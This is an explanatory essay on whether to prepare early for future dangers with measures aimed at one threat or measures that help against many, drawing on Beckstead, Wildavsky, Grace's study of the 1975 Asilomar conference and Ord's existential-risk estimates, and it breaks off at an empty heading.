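# Preparing early for future risks: measures aimed at one threat or useful against many

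## How early and how specific: two separate choices

People who prepare for a future danger have to decide when to begin and how closely to fit the preparation to that one danger. The danger may be a disease, a weapon, an asteroid or a new technology, and it may be decades away or never come. For example, a health ministry with money for one project could pay for a vaccine against one feared virus or for better ventilation in its hospitals. If that virus starts an epidemic, the vaccine could save a great many people, but it would be close to worthless against a different virus. Better ventilation helps a little against most airborne infections, including the ordinary ones that spread through hospitals every winter, but it will not stop an epidemic.

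The vaccine is a narrow measure, meaning its value depends on one particular threat arising in roughly the expected form. The ventilation is a broad measure, which helps against many threats or is worth having even if none arises. For either project, the ministry also has to decide whether to start this year or wait until people are falling ill abroad. The time between taking a measure and the expected arrival of the threat is called the lead time. Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from philosophers and researchers in and around effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

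### Four combinations

A measure can be early or late whether it is narrow or broad. The two choices are easy to confuse because early action tends to sound like a gamble on a precise forecast, and broad action like something slow and general, such as better schools.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | A physicist patents the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon | A government improves education for talented children |
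| **Late** | Biologists suspend some genetic experiments in 1974, when they already know how to do them | A hospital improves its ventilation while an epidemic spreads abroad |

The physicist was Leó Szilárd, and the dates come from MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a historical study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a collection of cases by the research group AI Impacts, counts action as early if it comes at least fifteen years before the predicted event. Lead time is therefore measured to the date when people expect the threat, even if it arrives sooner or later. Szilárd's patent may qualify although it came only eleven years before nuclear weapons, because AI Impacts judged it quite plausible that in 1934 he thought they were at least fifteen years off.

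Some threats have no expected date, only a small chance of striking in any given year. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) put Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the losses that a Nordic seed bank guards against in this group, because each could have happened immediately, yet a reasonable person would have expected to wait a decade or more. If an epidemic has a 5% chance of starting each year, the average wait is twenty years, which makes preparation today look very early. But the chance that it starts within five years is still about 23%, so a ministry would be misreading the average if it put the work off for fifteen years.

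In the same survey, AI Impacts scored "years in advance" and "specificity" as separate criteria, drawing on a list of six features that Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell had helped to identify. Evidence that forecasts fail over thirty years is a good reason to distrust early narrow measures, but hardly any reason to distrust early broad ones such as schooling. The two choices do affect each other, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to foresee its form (the philosopher Toby Ord calls this nearsightedness). This limits forecasting, but a planner can still choose any combination of timing and specificity in the table.

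### What a measure is worth

Planners usually use expected value to compare a measure that might do a great deal with one that will surely do something. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), explains "in expectation" as the goodness of a prospect relative to our uncertainty.

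Suppose the ministry's two projects cost the same, and it compares only the lives each would save over twenty years. (The numbers are invented.) The vaccine saves 50,000 people if its virus causes an epidemic, which has a 10% chance, so its expected value is 5,000 lives. The ventilation saves 3,000 people from ordinary infections whether or not there is an epidemic, and another 10,000 if there is any airborne epidemic, which has a 30% chance. Its expected value is 3,000 plus 3,000, or 6,000 lives, which is 1,000 more than the vaccine's.

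Suppose the ministry's scientists become more confident about which virus to fear. They still put the chance of some airborne epidemic at 30%, but they now give the one virus a 15% chance instead of 10%. The vaccine's expected value rises to 7,500, while the ventilation's stays the same. The vaccine ranks higher once the virus's probability passes 12%, so the ranking depends on whether the scientists can tell 10% from 15%, and it is doubtful that anyone can do that far in advance. Expected value also doesn't show how uneven the vaccine's benefit is, since at the original odds there is a 90% chance that it saves nobody.

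These sums assume that nobody else would have acted without the ministry, but somebody usually would. The counterfactual effect of a measure is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Beckstead gives the example of the light bulb. If Thomas Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later, so Edison's most obvious contribution was to make it available sooner. If foreign laboratories would have a vaccine ready a year into the epidemic, and 30,000 of the 50,000 deaths would occur in that first year, the ministry's vaccine saves 30,000 people and its expected value drops to 3,000. The ventilation needs the same correction, because hospitals eventually replace worn-out air systems anyway.

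The last idea is diminishing returns. If the ministry starts with its stuffiest wards, the first million it spends on ventilation does more than the tenth, which goes to wards where the air was already fairly good. Someone choosing now needs to know what the next million would achieve, and it may achieve little in a good cause on which others have already spent heavily. Ord uses this point to favour narrow measures, arguing that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow work on the gravest risks, according to *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. However, returns do not always fall from the start. An unfinished vaccine protects nobody, so spending on one may achieve nothing for years and then a great deal at once.

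### What makes a measure broad

Breadth is less obvious than the ministry example makes it look. Beckstead's thesis is about effects over millions of years or more, far beyond any ministry's plans, but its distinction between broad and targeted attempts to shape the future is the usual starting point on shorter scales too. He noticed that ordinary good deeds have ripple effects. Curing a child's blindness helps the child, then the people whom the child grows up to help, then others whom nobody could name in advance. Broad attempts, in Beckstead's words, "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted attempts aim at more specific effects or a fairly narrow class of ripples. He gives better education for talented youth as an example of a very broad attempt, and trying to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth as an example of a very targeted one. Teaching children to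 be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in between.

In a talk that July, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) drew the contrast differently than in the thesis. In the talk, targeted work addresses specific pivotal challenges, while broad work addresses humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. Hospital ventilation, for example, is broad by the talk's version because it works against many diseases, but much less so by the thesis's version because an engineer can predict fairly well what cleaner air will do.

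Two years later, Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, warned that people were using these words for several things at once, and listed six. People might mean how long the causal path is from a measure to its effect, how many separate paths there are, or how many possible futures the measure works in. They might also mean how many weak steps a path contains, whether a weak step comes early or late, or whether a few paths branch into many or many converge into a few. In a comment under the post, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed separating the two qualities that people most often mix up by calling a measure direct or indirect according to the number of steps, and narrow or broad according to the number of paths.

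The EA Forum entry gives an example of each extreme. Handing out bed nets is direct and narrow, because a family hangs up the net and it keeps off the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Promoting peace is indirect and broad, because peace could lower the risk of a great catastrophe in many ways, each through a long series of events.

A simple calculation shows why the two need separate words. If a plan needs six steps, each with an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain has only about a 26% chance of working (0.8 to the sixth power). With three such chains, all independent, the chance that at least one works rises to about 60%. Cotton-Barratt was therefore most suspicious of measures that are indirect and narrow, where one mistake anywhere in the reasoning could make the whole plan fail. He also thought that people should demand stronger proof for direct and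 narrow measures, since it is usually easier to get.

Independence is a large assumption here. Wiblin gives the example of lobbying for a change in education policy. The new law might have many good effects, but all of them depend on it passing. If it has a 30% chance of passing, the plan has at most a 30% chance of succeeding, however many paths open up afterwards. Counting steps is also partly subjective. Wiblin suggests counting anything less than 99% likely as a step, but admits that one person may combine steps that another would separate.

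Wiblin also worries that a step can work and still do harm, a possibility the arithmetic leaves out. If a plan has many ways of making people better at forecasting, and better forecasting turns out to be bad for the world, then all those extra paths lead to a bad outcome. He thinks that people who favour broad measures usually ignore this, and that their plans are less reliable than they look. His complaint seems fair, because having many paths makes a plan safer only if most of them lead to good outcomes.

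Whether a measure has many paths or few also depends on the goal. Wiblin's list puts the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, on the broader side because he is considering the goal of general human empowerment. The EA Forum entry puts bed nets on the narrow side because the goal there is to save lives from malaria. Both are right, so a description of a measure as broad is incomplete unless it names the goal.

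The number of ways a measure works is also separate from the range of threats it helps against. Ventilation works in essentially one way, by clearing the air, yet it helps against dozens of infections. A campaign against a single virus might combine a vaccine, a drug and border checks, but all of them are useless if that virus never comes. The range of threats matters most to someone who does not know which one is coming, so "narrow" here describes a measure whose value depends on one threat, however many ways it fights that threat.

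### Would it have been a good idea anyway?

Counting the threats that a measure might help against is laborious. Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, used a quicker test in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study of a February 1975 meeting in California on recombinant DNA. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the technique would produce new diseases. In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and the conference then wrote safety guidelines that allowed most of the work to continue. Grace asked of the precautions: were they useful mainly against the feared problem, or "would they have been a good idea anyway?"

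The halt does badly on this test. It delayed three types of experiment and slowed down promising research, and Grace could not say what other purpose it might have served. The rules for physical containment in laboratories do well, because they made labs safer however dangerous recombinant DNA turned out to be. The conference lies in between. It probably helped the science somewhat, because the organisers included scientific talks, partly because they thought guests would find a discussion of risks alone boring. But Grace points out that an ordinary scientific conference would presumably have done more for the same resources.

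The test therefore has two versions, which can give different answers. A measure passes the weak version if it has some value without the danger, as nearly every measure does. It passes the strict version only if that value is worth the cost. The ministry's ventilation saves 3,000 people even if no epidemic ever comes, so it may well pass the strict version. The vaccine might teach its makers something they can use on the next one, which would be enough to pass the weak version but far from enough to pass the strict one. The strict version is more useful, because a planner who accepts the weak one can call almost any project broad.

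### Hard cases

A seed vault stores samples of crop varieties so that growers can replace those lost elsewhere. It protects against this one kind of loss from almost any cause, including war, flood, plant disease or a broken freezer. If its founders had feared only nuclear war, and had been wrong to fear it, the vault would still have been worth building for the other reasons. If none of the causes were a real danger, it would be mostly an expense. So a measure can pass Grace's test for each danger separately but fail it for all of them together. AI Impacts noted that the first withdrawal from the Nordic vault came fairly quickly, and concluded that either the risk was near or the vault was not very specific to distant risks.

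Teaching people to forecast seems broad. It could help with epidemics, wars and harvests, and it would be useful even in a world without disasters. It is also indirect. The training has to improve forecasts, someone in power has to hear and believe them, and that person then has to act on them sensibly. Wiblin lists prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, among the broader measures for improving forecasts. This indirectness helps explain why he also uses forecasting as an example of a plan that might do harm.

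A treaty on one weapon is narrow almost by definition. AI Impacts described the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as specific to a particular threat, and nobody would have needed it if nuclear weapons had proved impossible to build. Within that threat, however, such a treaty applies broadly, even to wars that nobody has foreseen between countries that may now be friends. The inspectors and diplomats who make it work may also learn things that help with the next treaty, though that benefit is too uncertain to count on in advance.

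Grace gives basic research as an example of a generally useful response, and it stays useful even when a single threat is the reason for doing it. Among efforts to reduce risks from AI, she contrasts basic work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, which would have some value without the risk, with specific strategies for containing an AI system, which probably would not. Szilárd's efforts also differed in breadth, although they were all aimed at one weapon. AI Impacts did not think his secret patent was broadly useful in itself, but noted that it might have encouraged domestic nuclear research, which has other uses. His later campaign to keep findings from Germany mostly served to slow research abroad, and AI Impacts judged it even narrower.

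The scientists at the Asilomar conference wrote their laboratory rules to deal with recombinant DNA, which turned out to be fairly safe, but the rules had a broader effect. Fast progress had drawn in researchers from other fields who had never learned to handle microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. The rules forced the newcomers to learn. Paul Berg, who helped to organise the conference, and the geneticist George Church both told Grace that this was among the conference's most important results.

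It is less clear how much the same rules would have achieved if the danger had been real, because a measure can be useful against many small dangers and nearly useless against the large one that prompted it. Grace imagines that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance. These procedures halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape devastates civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month.

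Grace finds it unclear whether the scientists expected the general gain in safety, although she thinks they probably could have. Only the wider benefits that someone could have foreseen should count when judging a decision, but all of them count, including lucky ones, when judging how things turned out.

Breadth is a matter of degree, and AI Impacts scored it on a scale from 0 to 10. Rick Korzekwa, who wrote the survey, found that efforts against antibiotic resistance and solar storms each mixed very specific actions with quite general ones, and he rated the most specific ones he knew of. If he had rated the general ones, both efforts would have looked much broader. It therefore makes more sense to ask how broad a single measure is than how broad a whole campaign is.

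## The argument for measures that help against many threats

A ministry that chooses ventilation over the vaccine might reason like this:

1. People who prepare far ahead often expect the wrong threat, or the right threat in the wrong form.
2. A broad measure keeps most of its value when they are wrong, while a narrow one loses nearly all of it.
3. The everyday benefits of a broad measure are close to certain, while the benefit of a narrow one depends on the threat arriving.
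4. So when nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the threats, the broad measure does better.

The last step relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. The sociologist Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Knight used "risk" only for dangers that people can calculate and therefore insure against, and called the rest uncertainty. An insurer can work out a fair premium for house fires from records of thousands of them, but nobody has such records for a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

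The case for the first premise rests partly on the number of possible dangers. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the work of the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, quotes him as writing that "we cannot tell in advance which, if any" of them will prove real. One objection is that someone can be ignorant of the distant future and still know a good deal about one danger. Beckstead finds work on existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) attractive partly because it can succeed even if we know very little about the far future. For example, a diplomat could prevent a nuclear war next year without knowing how people will live in 2300.

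That is a good answer for dangers that already have a recognisable form, but it helps less with others. Even a society watching for disaster can look in the wrong place. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, whose work Short also reviews, argued that disasters are "not quite unforeseen", because institutions sort them into familiar categories in advance. People notice the first symptoms but concentrate on whatever moral or political weakness they already expected to make the damage worse.

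One objection to the second premise is that a broad measure may keep its value but still be of little use against the worst threat. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* compares lowering the chance of a threat with making society better able to withstand it. Either could work for Venice during the Black Death, but the paper suggests that lowering the chance may be more effective for artificial intelligence and extraterrestrials. This is a problem for measures that help people cope afterwards, but some broad measures, such as keeping the peace, lower the chance of many threats.

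The third premise is true of the ministry's ventilation, but an expected-value calculation gives no extra weight to certainty. A 10% chance of saving 50,000 people is still worth more than the certainty of saving 3,000. Other people are also most likely to be funding the measures with certain benefits already. The best reply is that the 3,000 is more trustworthy than the 10%. The ministry can count infections on its ventilated wards this winter, while the 10% is a guess that may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

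Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because a measure that keeps all of a small value can do worse than one with a modest chance of a huge value. The choice also depends on the size of each value and the probability at which the two measures break even. In the ministry's example, ventilation would save 3,000 people from ordinary infections and might save more in an epidemic, for an expected total of 6,000 lives. The vaccine would save 50,000 if its virus caused an epidemic. A ministry that picks ventilation to save the most lives is therefore acting as if that virus had less than a 12% chance of causing an epidemic (6,000 divided by 50,000), even if it has never estimated that chance.

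### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky made the case for general capacity in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He was writing about chemicals, nuclear power and medicines rather than the far future, and he thought modern governments put too much effort into preventing harms that might never happen. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he describes anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear. A government that bans the sale of a drug is using anticipation, while a drug industry that can invent medicines for new diseases adds to resilience.

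Anticipation and resilience do not match "narrow" and "broad" exactly. Ventilation is broad, but it is also a form of anticipation because it prevents infections. Wildavsky's argument mainly supports building general capacity, meaning money, skills and institutions that people can use whatever threat arrives. People have to build this capacity beforehand, so resilience also requires early action.

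Short identifies three principles behind the argument. The first is that certainty is never available. The second is that the same things bring both safety and harm, so a regulator who bans a drug because it injures some patients also takes it away from those it would have cured. The third, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, is that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. This is why he opposed state rescues of large firms. He found support in the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling, who observed that populations in harsh, changeable climates fluctuate more than those in mild ones but survive extremes better.

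Wildavsky (1979) gave a practical example in *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He proposed that a country keep several sources of energy instead of trying to guard against every possible failure of one. Solar power works on a small scale without central coordination, but a change in climate could weaken it, and it might not meet an unexpected demand for long bursts of high output. Nuclear power could fill those gaps, but he would want to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

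Wildavsky thought anticipation was a better strategy than resilience, but only under strict conditions: "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated." In Short's reading of the book, people must be able to predict the danger and know what to do about it. Doctors who expect influenza every winter and have a vaccine for it roughly meet both conditions. If people met only one, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience, because ill-informed prevention might do more harm than good.

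In earlier writings, Wildavsky also considered how bad a danger would be. In the 1979 letter, he recommends covering "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and admits that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagined conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

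These conditions conflict when a danger is both poorly understood and impossible to survive. The lack of knowledge favours resilience, since nobody knows what to prevent, but the severity favours anticipation, since people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, leaves a similar gap. He recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and a general emergency capacity for unfamiliar ones. That advice is sensible for most industries, but it doesn't settle what to do about an unfamiliar technology whose first failure people might not survive.

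### Are resources spent on the wrong danger lost?

Wildavsky's other main claim, made in the letter, was that a society which tries to guard against every conceivable danger will be unprepared for the unexpected one, partly because it has "sacrificed to anticipation" the resources it needs for resilience. His book gives examples from American injury law, such as doctors who order unnecessary tests in case a patient sues. A hospital that spends money on such tests has less left to respond to an epidemic.

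However, the whole sum is lost only if everything it bought is useless against other dangers. The comparison also depends on what people would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ministry spends 10 million preparing for a virus that never comes, and 4 million of this goes on laboratories and trained staff who can work on the next virus. The loss is then 6 million. If the treasury would have given only 2 million for general preparation without the scare, the ministry ends up with twice the general capacity it would otherwise have had.

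Public health is a real case of this kind. Short credits better health and lower death rates partly to extensive monitoring, and doubts the monitoring would have happened if governments had been as reluctant to anticipate dangers as Wildavsky wanted. Monitoring reveals previously unknown hazards, which helps people prevent some and cope with others. Douglas similarly wrote of anticipatory institutions "which give resilience to a human population".

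A 1981 accident in Binghamton, New York, shows what can happen without cheap precautions. An electrical fire in a state office building released toxic coolant from a transformer, and contaminated soot spread through the building and into the streets. According to the sociologist Lee Clarke, whose study of the accident Short reviews, the soot would have stayed in the mechanical room if the state had not exempted itself from its own fire code, which required builders to seal nearby ventilation shafts. The seals were meant to protect against fire, but they would also have contained a poison that the people who wrote the code may never have considered. The response was poor, even though the building was fairly new and the state had up-to-date science to call on. City, county, state and federal agencies negotiated for a long time over who was responsible and what level of contamination was acceptable.

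Wildavsky's strongest evidence is that rich societies are safer. *Richer is Safer* (Wildavsky, 1980) points out that between 1870 and 1970 safety from accident and disease rose with industry and wealth, except possibly at the highest levels. His later book compares two earthquakes. The one in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, a year later killed tens of thousands by his account (other estimates are well below that). But California had required builders to allow for earthquakes since the 1930s, which is anticipation. Some of the apparent effect of wealth therefore comes from precautions that wealthy places could afford.

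Katzman accepts that wealth brings safety on average but doubts that each further increase in wealth adds safety. He notes that Utah was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy. Wildavsky's claim about lost resources seems right for spending that leaves nothing useful behind, such as needless medical tests, but wrong as a general rule about preparing for predicted dangers.

### The historical record

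Another argument for broad measures is that we may be unable to foresee distant threats. The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions quotes the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who asked in 1973 whether Jeremy Bentham or Karl Marx could have foreseen the atom bomb or automation, and whether we can foresee the technology of the next century. Such ignorance counts against aiming at one distant problem, but it doesn't show that broad work would have succeeded. In the essay it quotes, his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart also suggested that the effects of an action usually fade like ripples on a pond. If so, broad work might not affect the distant future either.

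Beckstead illustrates the case for broad measures by imagining someone in 1500 who reads a novel about a device like the telephone and decides to help future people talk quickly over long distances. Drafting designs for telephones would be pointless. This person would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science, so that later generations could invent the device themselves. Beckstead says this advice holds when later people will want the same thing, they will be far better at getting it, and nobody can do much about it directly now.

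The EA Forum entry gives two similar examples, from the writers Brian Tomasik and Gwern Branwen. Tomasik thinks that an altruist in 1800 who bet on a specific issue would almost certainly have chosen badly, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom were important. Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse because he fears for humanity's survival. The Englishman would have done more good by helping the economy grow or making scientific discoveries.

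These examples are persuasive about distant opportunities, but threats are different. Failing to prepare for the telephone in 1500 only delays it a little, while failing to prepare for a catastrophe may leave no later generation to do the job better. Beckstead's third condition also fails whenever direct action is already possible. Toby Ord replies along these lines that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed only since about the mid-twentieth century. The altruist of 1800 had no such technologies to work on, so what was best then is a poor guide to what is best now.

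The long historical record of successful broad efforts is also weak evidence of what one more teacher or one more specialist would achieve, because broad efforts have been far more numerous than narrow ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that over two centuries ten million people tried to improve knowledge or institutions, and 10,000 of them made a difference that still matters today. Suppose also that a hundred people prepared for one distant danger, and two succeeded. Broad successes would outnumber narrow ones by 5,000 to one, yet someone who chose narrow work would have been twenty times as likely to succeed (2% against 0.1%).

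A defender of broad measures could answer that aiming at the wrong danger was fairly common, since many Europeans in 1500 took the Last Judgement as seriously as Branwen's student of the Apocalypse did. But hindsight also makes broad measures look better, since we count science as the broad choice partly because we know how well it turned out. Someone in 1500 who wanted to make humanity wiser might well have funded a monastery rather than a laboratory.

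Beckstead thinks it reasonable to ask in detail which specific existential risks are largest and how best to reduce them. But he prefers broad, indirect methods, such as better education and better politics, for smaller lasting improvements in the course of history, where the possibilities are endless and their importance is often unpredictable. The historical examples seem to support the same distinction. They are evidence for building general capacity against problems that nobody can yet describe, but much weaker evidence about threats that people can already study.

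### Risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord set out an approach that lies between these two kinds of work. He borrowed it from the study of global health, where researchers divide ill health into diseases such as cancer and heart disease, but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, because smoking makes several diseases more likely. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises existential risk in a similar way, and his leading example is a war between great powers. Governments at war, or afraid of one, may rush to build dangerous weapons and stop cooperating on everything else.

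To see how much a risk factor can matter, suppose that four separate threats each have a 1% chance of destroying civilisation this century if the great powers stay at peace, and a 3% chance if they fight. If the chance of such a war is 30%, each threat has a 1.6% chance overall, and the four add up to about 6.4%. Eliminating one threat would reduce the total by 1.6 percentage points. Preventing the war would reduce it by 2.4 points, without anyone needing to know which threat would otherwise have destroyed civilisation. Halving the chance of war would reduce it by 1.2 points, three quarters as much as eliminating one threat.

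The 6.4 points already include the 2.4, so adding them together would count the 2.4 twice. A pandemic caused by a war belongs under both headings, just as a smoker's lung cancer belongs under both smoking and cancer.

This is a strong reply to the worry that broad measures are too weak for the worst threats. A planner doesn't have to predict the threat, but still has to know that war makes it more likely, and by roughly how much. That is hard to estimate, because nobody can compare centuries with and without a great-power war in the nuclear age the way doctors can compare millions of smokers with non-smokers. It also isn't obvious how to lower the chance of war. Nuclear weapons may have discouraged the great powers from fighting, but they could also make a war far worse.

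### Progress that also creates danger

Many broad measures work by making society richer, better educated or more scientific, and the same progress can produce new threats. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that our power has grown enormously while our wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". Katzman notes that pessimists could say it is too early to judge nuclear weapons, engineered microorganisms and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. He answers that rich countries have abolished plague, famine and widespread infant death. That is a great achievement, but people can look back on a record of improving safety only if no disaster has already ended it.

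Beckstead distinguishes two effects that people often conflate when they praise progress. Speeding up development moves the world faster along its existing path, while a trajectory change alters the path. If a dangerous technology lies ahead on the existing path, faster development alone brings both the technology and the defences against it sooner.

Whether faster progress helps therefore depends on what speeds up. Suppose that a new weapon will arrive in 2050 and an effective defence in 2060, and that each year between them carries a 1% chance of disaster, for a total of a little under 10%. If general progress brings both forward by five years, the dangerous period still lasts ten years and the risk is unchanged. Ord's worry about power and wisdom applies if the defence is a treaty that diplomats will not finish until 2060, however fast the laboratories work. The weapon then arrives in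 2045, the dangerous period lasts fifteen years, and the chance of disaster rises to about 14%.

The usual reply is that people can choose which capacities to advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for one version of this idea, slowing dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones. The same thinking applies outside technology, so someone who accepts Ord's worry could fund diplomacy, disease monitoring or better government rather than general economic growth. Beckstead's own list of promising indirect work includes spreading humanitarian values and improving our "collective wisdom as stewards of the future".

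This reply works, but it takes away some of the appeal of broad measures. To choose protective capacities, a planner has to foresee how people will use them, and according to the first premise, we often lack that kind of foresight. The choice is fairly easy for hospital ventilation, which would be hard to turn into a weapon. It is much harder for basic research on viruses, because the same discovery could help someone make a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

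## The argument for measures aimed at one threat

If planners need foresight even to choose safe kinds of general progress, they might do better to use it on a single threat. People who favour narrow measures think that most of the danger comes from a few threats, and that general capacity does little against some of them. They also think that hardly anyone works on these threats directly, because the work benefits nobody today, so a little more of it should achieve a lot.

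### How much of the danger comes from a few threats?

Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk vary widely by threat. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an interview that covers the figures in his book. He put the total risk over the next century at about one in six, including about 10% from artificial intelligence and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. These two threats make up about four fifths of the total. He put the risk from natural pandemics at only one in 10,000.

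Ord reached his 10% estimate by multiplying two guesses: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He has better evidence about natural dangers. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and if natural dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. This record is weak evidence about engineered diseases, because they are new. Someone who engineers a disease as a weapon may also be trying to kill as many people as possible, while a natural germ often spreads better if its host survives.

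Even if Ord's figure for AI is double what it should be, the same two threats still account for about 70% of the total risk. But all of these figures are judgements about events that have never happened, and they may leave out some risks. Ord said in the interview that people had discovered many of the known risks only in the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular sign that these discoveries were coming to an end.

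*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects to ranking risks at all. Asking which risk is biggest makes sense only if the risks are nearly independent, and the essay criticises researchers for usually treating them that way. Ord does allow for some interaction, since he thinks great-power wars contribute more than a percentage point of existential risk, which is more than all natural dangers combined. Interaction makes the ranking less reliable, but it doesn't make narrow measures useless. A defence against engineered viruses still works if someone releases one because of a war. The objection is more serious if civilisation could collapse under several moderate disasters at once, because each might look too small to deserve its own measure.

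### What general capacity leaves undone

Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the outcome of many, perhaps all, risks depends on how well groups such as governments and scientific communities work. Helping these groups think and act better would therefore make society more resilient to many kinds of danger. This is plausible, but a capable group still has to do the work specific to each threat. A well-run health ministry that lacks a vaccine still has to develop one, and people die while it does so.

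Asteroids are a clear example. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher Thorstad describes the Space Guard Survey, a group of projects that the United States Congress funded to track dangerous objects near the Earth. Since the 1990s it has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Good schools and honest officials make such a survey easier to organise, but someone still has to find the asteroids and track their orbits. General capacity is enough only if people can turn it into a specific defence between the first warning and the disaster.

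A more ambitious argument for general work is that AI threatens humanity's existence only through human frailty, which people already have good reasons to reduce, so they needn't spend much more on studying doomsday scenarios. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, rejects that conclusion. It isn't clear that every such risk depends on human frailty, and defining frailty broadly enough to cover them all makes the claim trivial. Reducing the relevant failings may also require research into the scenarios, presumably because someone has to find out which failings are dangerous. Finally, a society can pay for both kinds of work. That is true, but with a fixed budget more of one means less of the other, so it still matters what additional money would achieve in each.

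### Why so few people do the work

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that humanity spends less than 0.001% of world output, or at most about $1 billion a year, on targeted efforts to reduce existential risk. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he also told a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, that we spend less on securing our long-term potential than on ice cream. This comparison doesn't show how much spending would be enough. Wiblin and colleagues note that in 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

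Some of these fields have remained small. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means trying to make AI systems do what people intend and limiting the harm if they don't. For many other risks, the number is in the tens. The organisation also says that climate change receives over ten times more investment than engineered pandemics. But some problems within a large field can still be neglected. In Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers*, Ord said that only a fraction of the huge amount of work on climate change looks at the worst outcomes.

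Narrow work on distant threats may be neglected because it offers little to anyone who might pay for it. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that indirect ways of reducing existential risk, such as better education, also bring large benefits soon. Partly for this reason, governments and philanthropists already give them a great deal of attention. Parents notice a better school within a year or two, but people may never know that a measure prevented a catastrophe in 2070.

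The pattern has exceptions. Greaves and Tarsney consider long-term forecasting, a broad measure, quite neglected. They also note that more than half of the world's countries have health systems below the minimum standards of the International Health Regulations. They find an earlier calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie convincing. It counted only the reduction in extinction risk from pandemics, but on most of the risk estimates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie surveyed, raising every country to the standards would still save more lives per dollar, in expectation, than handing out bed nets.

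Neglect matters because returns diminish as spending grows. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that knowledge grows with the logarithm of the resources put into science, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount. Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that something similar holds for work on problems of unknown difficulty, as long as spending is neither very small nor very large. On this rule, going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. An extra million dollars would then achieve about 700 times as much in a field that has received $1 million as in an otherwise similar field that has received $1 billion.

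*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that researchers give neglectedness too much weight because it is often the easiest factor to estimate. The value of working on a problem depends on its neglectedness multiplied by its importance and its tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. A problem with a tenth of the usual funding is a poor choice if progress on it is a hundred times harder. This calculation applies only to the next person or dollar, because if every researcher left the crowded problems, those would soon become the neglected ones.

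Ord claims that broad work gets tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow work, but this comparison counts everything from primary schools to peace talks as broad work. The gap is a good reason to doubt that one more dollar for schools would do much to reduce existential risk. It is a weak reason to doubt the value of more funding for long-term forecasting, which is broad but has little money.

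### Neglected for a good reason?

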